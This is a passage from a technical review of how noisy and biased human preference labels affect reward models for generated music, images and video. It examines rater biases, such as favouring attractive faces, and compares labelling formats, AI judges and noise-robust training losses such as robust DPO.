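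The annotators' short listening times suggest that they judged mostly by a clip's opening, and two other results support this. They listened only slightly longer to longer clips (correlation 0.28). For clips lasting one to two minutes, the reward model predicted 87.7% of their musicality votes from the first 10 seconds and 90.4% from up to 120 seconds, though these figures come from only 73 pairs. On Music Arena, the figures were 64.2% and 81.1%, so the rest of the clip helped much more there.

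In listening tests, people tend to prefer the louder of two otherwise identical clips, so audio engineers match the clips' loudness before comparing them. A developer can measure the effect by playing raters the same clip at two volumes.

### Attractive faces

For images, the most direct measurement concerns faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the pictures were AI-generated, though half were real photographs of celebrities. Participants then rated how attractive each face was.

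Among the real photographs alone, people tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive. This happened both when the instructions were about image quality (p = 0.0018) and when they were about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The bias was larger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028).

Some of this may not be bias. Mannering and colleagues assume that the photographs were about equally good, but those of the more attractive faces may have had better lighting or focus. The same people gave both the rankings and the attractiveness ratings, so their first answers may have influenced their second.

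In a leaderboard simulated from the rankings, generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 out of 100 finished 124 Elo points ahead of real faces that averaged 34.1, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Asking about quality instead of aesthetic preference reduced the lead only from 131 points to 117. When the real faces were more attractive, at 63.5 against 53.7, they led by just 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller.

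Reward models show the same leaning toward attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs and compared the strength of each edit with the resulting score. Of all the attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose annotation instructions stressed fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. This is consistent with the effect of wording on the participants, though the reward models also differ in other ways. On unedited photographs, attractiveness had a correlation of 0.35 with HPSv3's score and accounted for about 12% of the variation.

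This leaning can lead HPSv2.1 to give higher scores to pictures that contradict the prompt. The researchers gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In another experiment, fine-tuning on reward models made the generated faces younger and more often female.

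A developer who has measured a bias can subtract it. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a simple correction cut the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction relies on a model that predicts attractiveness, which was trained on labels that may also be biased.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic biases from human preference data into image reward models, using generated pictures of people of different genders and ethnicities doing the same thing, such as baking. Raters may not be the only source of these biases, because reward models usually start from networks already trained on captioned pictures.

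### Brightness and colour

Reward models trained on different data sets can also favour different styles. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of generators that fill in missing parts of a picture, found that the reward model PickScore favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Training one generator with another reward model, HPSv2, made its pictures too bright, too intricate and unnaturally vivid. A different generator trained with HPSv2 produced attractive pictures, so the harm depends on the generator as well as the reward model.

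*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) looked for the source in the votes. It sampled 1,000 pairs from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, the training data for HPSv2 and PickScore, and had GPT-4 score the pictures for brightness, composition and colour. Winning and losing pictures differed substantially on all three in HPDv2 but only marginally in Pick-a-Pic.

This explains HPSv2's preference better than PickScore's, since marginal differences give no obvious reason to favour dim pictures. It also doesn't prove that HPDv2's raters overvalued bright colours. Many of their pairs came from generators of very unequal quality, so the winners may have deserved their higher scores for composition and colour. Researchers could isolate the effect by asking people to compare copies of one picture that differ only in brightness or saturation.

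### Whose taste the votes record

Paid raters may have different preferences from a product's users. Cideron and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing services often recruit raters in countries where the product isn't available, and that musical taste varies between cultures. Paid raters also have less reason to care about the music, so they need instructions, and those instructions can introduce bias too.

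Users aren't a neutral sample either. In the music demonstration, awarding a trophy was optional, so the votes come only from people who chose to give one. Cideron and colleagues also warn of majority bias, in which the preferences of the group that supplies most of the feedback crowd out other styles.

This can happen even if every vote is sincere. They give "upbeat workout music" as a prompt that could equally mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat. Suppose 70% of listeners always prefer the technopop and 30% always prefer the guitar. The Bradley–Terry model turns that split into a score gap of 0.85. A generator that originally made both equally often, trained with the usual KL penalty, would then make guitar music this often:

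| Weight of the KL penalty, β | Share of guitar music |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% |

If the penalty is weak, three in ten listeners would almost never hear what they like, unless the developer changed what the reward model represents, for example by personalising it.

### Dissenting votes as noise or as information

The best argument for treating dissenting votes as noise is that some of them express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, they found that one person had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Preserving those ratings as three points of view would make no sense.

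The best argument for treating dissent as information is that it is partly predictable. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings and more educated people lower ones, a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't produce. Models also predicted ratings better when adapted to the individual rater.

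However, the raters' recorded traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%, but they were bound to explain more because the requests ranged from harmless to dangerous. The traits still leave most of the disagreement unexplained, and some of it may come from differences in how people understood the question. Similarly, Dutta and colleagues found that people rated pictures differently for a T-shirt than for a phone background.

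Both arguments can be right about different votes in the same data set. Asking raters the same question again can identify those who answer at random, but it can't detect a shared bias, because a rater who always chooses the more attractive face will give the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

### Removing inconsistent raters

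Ghafouri and colleagues also used the *PluriHarms* ratings to argue that inconsistent raters can push results in one direction. They report that filtering out these raters shifted average ratings by 13 points out of 100 and, for 18.6% of requests, reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

Their appendix supports smaller numbers. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing panels from everyone, removing the less consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half reversed it on 11. The published figure appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, although a developer would remove only one half. The 13 points is the gap between the halves, so removing one of them would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

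The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests, and doesn't use repeated ratings. A rater who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a dangerous one may therefore look less consistent than a rater who condemns every request on the subject. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. Li and colleagues also selected mostly borderline requests, which makes reversals more likely.

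Two pairs of reworded requests provide better evidence of shared bias. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests in each pair had the same meaning, but nearly a quarter of each pair's raters scored them more than 30 points apart. For the pair about finding weaknesses in software, these differences cancelled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging the ratings of about 90 people per pair therefore removed the effect of wording for the software requests but not for the reactor requests, assuming the two reactor requests are equally harmful.

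The 18.6% figure shouldn't be applied to pictures or sound. A harm verdict depends on whether a rating crosses a fixed threshold, so a lenient rater can change it, whereas leniency usually cancels out when raters compare two outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that comparing two concrete outputs can be easier than judging an abstract quality, and that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

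Their warning applies better to close comparisons. Someone forced to choose between two nearly identical pictures of a red bicycle may have no more preference than the person who rated "Hello". Wording has an effect here too, since people ranking faces favoured attractive ones more when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference. And if a developer drops raters for disagreeing with the panel, any bias the panel shares will become stronger.

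## Collecting preference labels that agree better

Asking more people is the simplest way to get a more dependable label. If each rater picks the more popular of two outputs 70% of the time, the majority of three picks it 78% of the time and the majority of nine 90% of the time. But nine votes on one pair cost as much as single votes on nine pairs, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between better labels and more of them.

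### Many pairs or many votes

For training, the (1 − 2e)² factor from the flip formula, where e is the share of wrong labels, gives a rough comparison. This is what 9,000 votes would buy:

| Votes per pair | Pairs | Labels that match the popular choice | Equivalent number of error-free comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 70% | 1,440 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 78% | 970 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 90% | 640 |

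For the same total number of votes, collecting one vote per pair of outputs is more than twice as useful as collecting nine. Part of the difference comes from reducing each panel of nine to its majority, which gives a 9–0 vote and a 5–4 vote the same label. Training on all nine votes avoids this, but they still cover only one pair of outputs.

The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing each pair, which includes the computing time to generate two videos and may include paying someone to check them. By the same formula, once preparing a pair costs about as much as one vote, three votes per pair are better value than one. Once it costs about as much as three votes, nine are better value than three.

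Cheap labels also lose their advantage as budgets grow. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this on five text-classification tasks, pricing an accurate label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best above that. These tasks have right answers and the prices were arbitrary, so the dollar thresholds won't carry over to preferences, though the general pattern might.

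The labels in a test set also affect how good a reward model appears to be. Suppose two reward models pick the more popular output 80% and 75% of the time. They would score 62% and 60% against single votes, and 74% and 70% against panels of nine. Single votes are still slightly better for finding out which model is ahead. The gap between the two scores is about four times the standard error of each score with 9,000 single votes, and about three times with 1,000 panels, which take the same number of votes.

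However, a score of 62% doesn't show whether the errors come from the reward model or the labels. Panels are better when a developer needs to know how good a reward model is, or wants to study the pairs it gets wrong. Collecting repeated votes on a few hundred pairs within a larger set of single votes would also give an estimate of the accuracy ceiling.

The number of votes can vary from pair to pair. SpeechJudge adds a third rater only if the first two disagree. When there are only two possible answers, this gives the same verdicts as always asking three people, and it takes an average of 2.4 votes if each rater is right 70% of the time. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) instead stops collecting labels for an image once confidence in the answer passes a threshold. In simulations with a limit of 15,000 labels, this covered about 23% to 50% more images. But those images had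 true labels, whereas two pictures that raters like almost equally could use up the maximum number of votes without producing a clear winner.

### Pass or fail

Asking annotators a different question may raise agreement without requiring more votes. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label generated videos in two ways. They compared two videos in one task, and in the other they judged whether a single video passed or failed a stated criterion, such as whether people and objects kept their shape, motion obeyed physics, or the video matched its prompt.

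| | Pass or fail | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Agreement rate | 77% | 55% |

The agreement rates make the difference look larger than it is. Combined with the kappas, they imply that chance agreement was 55% for pass/fail but only 30% for comparisons. If the paper calculates agreement in the usual way, annotators must have had at least four answers to choose from when comparing videos, because chance agreement can't fall below 33% with three. Some of them probably disagreed only about whether to call a tie. With two answers used equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would correspond to 67% agreement.

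Comparing alphas may also favour pass/fail labels. A collection of single videos can range from clean to badly deformed, while two videos made from the same prompt are often similar, which tends to lower alpha. Lian and colleagues also don't report how many videos the five people labelled or give a margin of error.

A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on pairs, so the researchers build pairs from the pass–fail labels. They treat every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. For example, 60 passes and 40 fails produce 2,400 pairs from only 100 separate judgements. The researchers labelled 250,000 videos for training and drew 350,000 pairs from them.

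This method rarely produces a reversed pair, because both labels have to be wrong. If annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate on good and bad videos, 77% agreement means each label is wrong about 13% of the time. The chance-agreement figure implies that about two-thirds of the labels were the same. Under these assumptions, about 1.5% of pass–fail pairs would be reversed. In another 30%, one label would be wrong and both videos would belong in the same category, which weakens the training signal without reversing it.

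However, the labels don't rank two videos that received the same answer. If one answer is twice as common as the other, about 55% of randomly chosen pairs share a label.

Pairing videos across prompts might teach a reward model to score the subject instead of the quality if, for example, videos of gymnasts fail more often than videos of people at desks. In the researchers' tests, however, accuracy on deformity and physics was almost the same for both kinds of pairs. It was 76.7% for cross-prompt pairs and 76.8% for same-prompt pairs on familiar generators, and 79.5% and 79.2% on new ones. A preference for certain subjects should also do little harm in group-based training, which compares outputs for the same prompt.

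### A loss for ties

Pass–fail pairs teach a reward model to score passes above fails, but they don't limit how much its scores for passing videos can differ. It might give one passing video an extremely high score because of some irrelevant feature, which the generator would then learn to reproduce. Lian and colleagues therefore add 150,000 pairs in which both videos passed, and train with this loss:

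loss = −μ log σ(d) − (1 − μ) log σ(−d)

Here, d is the difference between the two scores. For a pass–fail pair, μ is 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For two passes, μ is 0.5, and the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3.

Suppose the reward model scores a failed video 0 and three passing videos 3, 3 and 8. In group-based training, their advantages are −1.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.6, so the two good videos that scored 3 become slightly less probable. If the tie loss has lowered the 8 to 3.5, the advantages are −1.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and all three good videos become more probable. The loss helps less when every video in the group passes, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small gaps between scores again.

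The researchers don't treat two failed videos as a tie, since one may be far worse than the other. They trained reward models with and without these pairs and used each to tune the video generator HunyuanVideo:

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Realism of people in the tuned videos | Motion quality of the tuned videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
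| Pass–fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pass–fail, pass–pass and fail–fail | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Adding pass–pass ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy but clearly raised both scores for the tuned videos. Those scores are automatic, so they don't show whether viewers would notice the improvement.

### Whether pass/fail works for taste

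*SoliReward* covers only visible faults, physics and fit to the prompt. Its appendix suggests counting two videos that pass as a tie only if they are equally good. By that standard, the tie loss is unsuitable for beauty, because two acceptable portraits may differ greatly in appeal.

Pass/fail labels also reintroduce differences in how lenient people are. Suppose two people rank a set of pictures identically, but one passes the top 70% and the other the top 30%. They would agree on every comparison but on only 60% of the pass/fail labels. A clear written criterion can bring their thresholds closer for defects such as a melted hand, but is hard to write for an attractive composition. The higher agreement that Lian and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for judgments of taste.

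Reliable labels didn't guarantee a reliable reward model, even for judging how well a video fit its prompt. The model was 79.0% accurate on videos from the generator used in its training but 60.3% accurate on videos from other generators.

### Checklists

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) break a judgement into many yes-or-no questions, 61 for each image and 64 for each video. They worked with a specialist company to train and select annotators, and gave them more than ten examples for each kind of judgement. The annotators answered about five million questions on 48,000 images and 33,000 videos. Their answers were consistent 89.3% of the time for both images and videos.

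The 89.3% consistency may overstate how well people agreed. If 90% of the answers to a question are the same, it corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.41, compared with 0.79 if the answers are evenly split. The answers were unbalanced enough that Xu and colleagues rebalanced them before training.

The questions are also related, because the researchers made them by splitting graded scales. If a five-level scale becomes four questions about whether a picture reaches each level above the lowest, two people who choose neighbouring levels will still give the same answer to three of them.

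A checklist doesn't settle how much each quality matters. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The researchers learn the weights w from people's comparisons of 44,000 pairs of images and 1,795 pairs of videos, so people's overall preferences still determine, for example, how much sharpness counts relative to composition.

VisionReward's advantage was clearest on one video test, where it picked the preferred video in 72.1% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the earlier VideoScore model. On another video test, it scored 74.4%, slightly below the 75.4% of PickScore, which was made for still images. On the researchers' own image test, VisionReward scored 59.5% and PickScore 57.6%, a small difference for a test of 500 pairs. Consistent answers to narrow questions did not make overall preferences between images easy to predict.

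### Are comparisons easier than ratings?

The pass/fail result seems to contradict the common claim that people judge more consistently when they compare outputs than when they rate them. A larger study of images has a similar result. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 judgements of how well pictures from four generators matched 2,000 prompts, using four formats:

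| Format | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Judging the picture against each word of the prompt | 0.66–0.82 |
| Answering questions about the prompt's contents | 0.57–0.75 |
| Giving one overall rating | 0.36–0.78 |
| Choosing between two pictures | Averages of 0.45 and 0.49 on two sets of prompts |

Comparisons were usually less reliable than the detailed formats. But as in *SoliReward*, the two pictures in a comparison shared a prompt, so they probably differed less than pictures judged one at a time. In a fairer test, the same people would rate and compare the same outputs, and researchers would then check how often two people's ratings put each pair in the same order.

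The format can also change which generator ranks last. On one set of prompts, Imagen had the lowest average on overall ratings, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest on questions about the contents.

Comparisons still remove the effects of rater leniency and of differences between batches, which matters most for judgements of taste. A narrow question helps more than a comparison when people disagree because they are judging different things, such as when one rater judges whether the door is blue and another judges whether the picture is pretty.

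### Ties and sliders

People often have no preference, and a tie button lets them say so. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pictures chosen by two reward models, and 49.5% of answers were "unsure". If those people had been forced to choose and had guessed, about half the recorded preferences would have been random.

People also disagree about ties, because they differ in how much better one output must be before they name it the winner. A slider avoids this problem by recording the size of the difference. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, replies that listeners called tied differed by an average of 3.9 points out of 100, while replies with a declared winner differed by 27.9.

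Slider ratings can also be corrected later. If someone rated the first reply 70 and the second 72, subtracting the second reply's average advantage of 2.6 points would put the first slightly ahead. A button press for the second reply can't be corrected this way. But people use sliders differently, so the difference between one person's two ratings is more useful than either rating alone.

### Screening raters

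One question with an obvious answer is a weak test of attention, because someone who guesses passes it half the time. With ten such questions and a pass mark of nine, a guesser passes about 1% of the time, while a careful person who gets 3% of questions wrong passes about 97% of the time.

Attention checks with obvious answers can miss people who pay too little attention to judge close pairs. In the follow-up by Broukhim and colleagues in which single-rater reliability fell to 0.032, ten of the 22 listeners hardly varied their ratings, despite the usual attention check. When the researchers split the listeners by how long they took, the faster half's ratings showed no measurable difference between replies. The slower half needed a gap of 19.6 points to name a winner, close to the 19.0 points needed in the main experiment. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the problem, so it needs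 repeating, but it suggests that response times can reveal inattention that a nonsense question misses.

Repeated questions are a safer screen than agreement tests like HPDv3's, which also exclude people with unusual but steady tastes.

### Naming the qualities

Splitting "better" into named qualities helps only if those qualities are the ones that matter. Collins and colleagues trained reward models on about 5,000 pictures that people had rated for satisfaction. One model learned the overall rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve qualities, such as distortion, brightness and whether the objects matched the prompt, and combined them into an overall score. With the same number of training pictures, the direct model predicted people's ratings better, and its labels would have cost less.

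The researchers then invented a target that depended on exactly three qualities. A model trained on those three beat one trained on the final score alone. Adding other qualities helped little, and replacing the three with the wrong ones sharply reduced accuracy. AI models supplied all the labels for separate qualities in both experiments, so the results may partly reflect those models' mistakes. The experiments also used only one simple way of combining the qualities.

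People were often unable to choose a winner on the separate qualities:

| Question | "Unsure" answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 49.5% | 53 seconds |
| Which is more distorted? | 31.3% | 56 seconds |
| Which is more photorealistic? | 37.5% | 19 seconds |
| Which is more captivating? | 62.5% | 20 seconds |
| Which is funnier? | 98.6% | 13 seconds |

Answering all eight questions about image quality took 186 seconds, about as long as three and a half overall judgements. The distortion question did produce more definite answers, which is consistent with other studies that found better agreement on visible faults.

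### What discarding close pairs costs

Developers can also raise agreement by dropping the pairs on which people differ. Suppose three people vote on each pair, each picks the more popular output 70% of the time, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. The developer then keeps 37% of pairs, and 93% of their labels are correct. With 9,000 votes on 3,000 pairs, that leaves 1,110 pairs, which provide as much information as about 810 error-free comparisons. The same number of votes would be equivalent to about 970 error-free comparisons if the developer kept the majority label for every pair, and about 1,440 if each vote were on a different pair.

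The discarded pairs may also contain information that the rest lack. A reward model can learn from an even split that two outputs should have similar scores. Without such pairs, training would not penalize it for giving those outputs very different scores.

Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which people agreed, which left 531 and 725 from two sets of about 1,000 each. Agreement on side-by-side comparisons, which they hadn't used to choose the prompts, rose only from 0.45 to 0.47 in the first set and from 0.49 to 0.54 in the second. On the remaining prompts, the different labelling formats contradicted one another less often about which generator was better. But prompts can cause disagreement because they need specialist knowledge, such as what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like, or because they are open to interpretation, such as "a futuristic sculpture". Testing a generator only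 on the remaining prompts could miss that it handles both kinds poorly.

For music, Ma and colleagues reduced 2,800 records from Music Arena to 1,340 by removing failed generations, ties and votes that both clips were bad. They had good reason to drop the ties, since users may differ in how big a difference they need to hear before they pick a winner. But a vote that both clips are bad is one of the few signs in comparison data that the better clip still isn't good enough.

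### AI judges as a filter

AI ratings can help identify which pairs need more human votes. Broukhim and colleagues had three AI models rate the same replies as their human participants. When a model gave two replies very different ratings, people tended to agree more about that prompt. The correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.40, but they appeared with all three models and for both speech and text.

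The researchers then grouped prompts by how far apart one of the models, GPT-4o, rated the two replies. In the fifth of prompts with the widest gaps, one person's ratings matched the full panel's choice 76% of the time for speech and 78% for text. In the other groups, they matched 49% to 64% of the time. The researchers suggest using two raters for the prompts with wide gaps and three for the rest, which they say would require about 33% fewer ratings for the wide-gap prompts. Since those are only a fifth of all prompts, the overall saving would be about 7%.

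Using AI ratings to decide how many votes each pair gets is safer than using them to discard close pairs, because people still judge every pair. But it doesn't protect against biases that the AI shares with the raters. For example, both might strongly prefer an attractive face, so the pair would look easy and receive fewer votes.

### AI judges as substitutes

An AI judge may do well on easy pairs and poorly on the close ones that dominate preference training. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on generated videos with sound. It matched people's choices on 80% of 200 pairs from generators of clearly different quality, but on only 60% of another 200 in which both clips came from the same generator and prompt. With so few pairs, the 60% figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 67%.

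Huang and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed on the hard pairs, so the 60% doesn't show how far Gemini fell short of a human rater. On other pairs from a single generator, agreement between people has ranged from 60% for the music clips in *MusicRL* to around 84% for the videos in *Reward Lightning* (implied by its kappa).

The researchers had people, rather than Gemini, label all 9,146 hard pairs and name the qualities behind each choice. Gemini then wrote explanations, and the team kept only the 4,436 that fitted both the human choice and the reasons given. The final stage of training used the human labels on nearly all the hard pairs, including many where Gemini couldn't explain the preference.

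The resulting reward model matched people on 66% of 250 new hard pairs. After the team used it to tune the generator LTX-2, 20 people chose among three versions of each clip. They preferred the version tuned with the reward model 62% of the time, one tuned on separate automatic measures 28% and the original 10%. The comparison didn't include a version tuned with an AI judge that had no human labels, so it doesn't show how much those labels contributed.

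Newer judge models haven't always matched people better. On the musicality votes in CMI-RewardBench, Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people 70.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 65.8%, compared with 75.2% for people who labelled the pairs again. Broukhim and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash's ratings of written replies had a correlation of 0.48 with people's, compared with 0.69 for the older GPT-4o, though the two models were about equal on speech. A developer should therefore check each new judge against human votes on pairs as closely matched as those it will label.

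An AI labeller that gives consistent answers still needs to be checked against people. Qwen3-Omni, another model that Ma and colleagues tested, gave the same musicality verdict 94% of the time when asked twice but agreed with people only 60% of the time. Its labels were still useful as a first stage of training. Training the music reward model on 110,000 of them before human judgements raised its accuracy, averaged over musicality and fit to the prompt, from 72.2% to 76.1%. The training on human judgements also reduced the reward model's agreement with Qwen3-Omni on musicality from 81% to 64%.

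## Training methods that allow for noisy labels

Developers often can't ask the raters again, so some researchers change the training instead of the labels. Their methods depend on why they think a label is wrong. The rater may have made a random mistake, guessed on a close pair, been biased or had unusual taste. The studies below cover images or text, not audio or video.

### Soft labels and label smoothing

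The usual Bradley–Terry loss treats the recorded winner as certain. A soft label replaces that certainty with a share s, such as the share of raters who chose picture A:

loss = −s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d)

Here d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals s. SoliReward's loss for ties is the case where s is 0.5. Training on every vote separately has the same effect, so soft labels help only if the developer would otherwise keep just the majority's choice. They also need more than a few votes per pair, because small panels are often unanimous even when a larger group would disagree, and a unanimous vote gives the same label as the majority's choice.

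In *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate, without collecting extra votes, the share that each picture would get. They score both pictures with PickScore, rescale the scores so that no two differ by more than 1, and convert the difference into a probability p that the higher-scoring picture wins. The rescaling keeps p from exceeding 73%. They then multiply the quantity inside the DPO loss by 2p − 1 and a constant. If the rescaled scores differ by 0.1, p is 52.5% and 2p − 1 is only 0.05, so the pair barely affects training.

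This method ignores near-ties, whereas a true soft label would train the generator to treat the two pictures as about equally good. It also discards the rater's choice and always labels the picture with the higher PickScore as the winner, so any bias in PickScore passes into the labels. Lu and colleagues report better automatic scores than earlier methods with less training compute, but they also changed how training reconstructs the path from noise to picture, so the soft labels may not account for all of the improvement.

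Label smoothing needs only one vote per pair. The developer picks a small number ε and sets s to 1 − ε for the recorded winner. With ε at 0.1, a single vote never pulls the gap above 2.2, which limits the damage from one mistaken click. But on average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping more labels. Suppose a 20% slip rate has again cut an 80% preference for A to a recorded 68%. Smoothing with ε at 0.2 lowers the target to 61% and the gap from 0.75 to 0.44, when the correct gap is 1.39.

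### Subtracting the effect of random flips

Robust DPO tries to restore the original gap. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed, and use this loss:

loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded order − ε × loss on the opposite order] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. In the example above, it would recover the 80% preference from the recorded 68%. The two weights grow quickly as the flip rate approaches one half:

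| Assumed flip rate | Weight on the recorded order | Weight subtracted for the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 45% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 49% | 25.5 | 24.5 |

The formula divides by zero at 50%. Just below 50%, the loss is a small difference between two large numbers, so a few labels can change it a lot.

The method can be unstable at lower flip rates too. In ordinary DPO, the push from a pair fades once the generator strongly favours the recorded winner. Robust DPO adds the subtracted weight in the last column to every push, so at a 40% flip rate the push never falls below 2, compared with a maximum of 1 in ordinary DPO. The same minimum applies to reversed pairs, which push the generator in the wrong direction. If each pair has one vote, a flexible generator can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between recorded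 winner and loser forever, unless votes on similar pairs counteract this.

A more stable alternative is to include label flips in the predicted probability, (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d), and fit that to the recorded votes. With unlimited votes and the correct flip rate ε, this loss leads to the same gap d as the clean loss, although Chowdhury and colleagues object that the two losses aren't equal on average. A label that strongly contradicts the model barely changes it.

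Both corrections depend on the flip rate, which developers rarely know. Overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. If a picture gets 68% of the recorded votes and developers assume that 30% of votes were flipped, the correction implies that 95% of people prefer the picture. If they assume 32% or more, the implied share is 100% or more, which no finite gap between the two pictures' scores can match.

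Real labeling errors are also more common on close pairs, so a single error rate for the whole data set will be wrong for most of it. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with a 95% preference for one output and no flipped labels, and half are close, with a 70% preference and 20% of labels flipped. The average flip rate is 10%. Correcting every pair for that average raises the clear pairs from 95% to an impossible 106%, while the close pairs rise from a recorded 62% to 65%, which is still lower than the true 70%.

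Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO only on text. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs, each with a clear winner. They reversed each label with a 40% probability and gave the method the exact rate. Robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and DPO with label smoothing scored 0.83. When they instead trained a separate reward model first, smoothing helped, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

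The gain was smaller on the HH-RLHF chatbot preferences, whose flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried assumed rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best, far below the 39% that Pan and colleagues estimate. According to an AI judge, robust DPO improved the win rate of the larger of two chatbots by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. Label smoothing used the same 10% rate, which suited robust DPO, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

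### A mean and a spread for each picture

HPSv3, the reward model that Ma and colleagues trained on HPDv3, needs no flip rate. It gives each picture a mean score μ and a spread s, and treats the picture's actual score as a random draw from a normal distribution. The chance that A beats B is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both draws, which is close to

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + π(s_A² + s_B²)/8))

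If A's mean score is 2 points higher than B's and neither score has any spread, A wins 88% of the time. With a spread of 2 for each picture, A wins about 73% of the time. A vote for B then gives a loss of 1.30 instead of 2.13, so a surprising label on an uncertain picture changes the scores less. The spread has the same role as in Thurstone's model.

Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without the spread:

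| Test set | Accuracy with the ordinary loss | Accuracy with a mean and a spread |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |

These gains are modest. A 2.2-point gain would mean 11 more correct answers on the original 500-example test for Pick-a-Pic. Changing the network affected accuracy much more. With the spread in both cases, accuracy on HPDv3 was 66.3% for a 2-billion-parameter network and 76.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

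The training data may have contained little noise for the new loss to handle, because the researchers had already filtered their annotated pairs for high agreement. Single, unfiltered votes would be a harder test. The spread also can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. If fans of technopop and fans of guitar music disagree about a clip, the model can mark its score as uncertain but can't show which group likes the clip.

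### Using the generator's own doubts

Zhang and colleagues look for suspicious labels during training. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, rests on an observation from image classification: networks tend to learn the common pattern in their labels first and memorise the exceptions later. The method keeps averaged copies of the generator from earlier in training. For each copy it calculates ℓ, how much more training has raised the probability of the recorded winner than that of the loser. It then combines two measures:

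u = (average confidence that the label is wrong) × (variance of ℓ across the copies)

weight = 1 / (1 + k·u)

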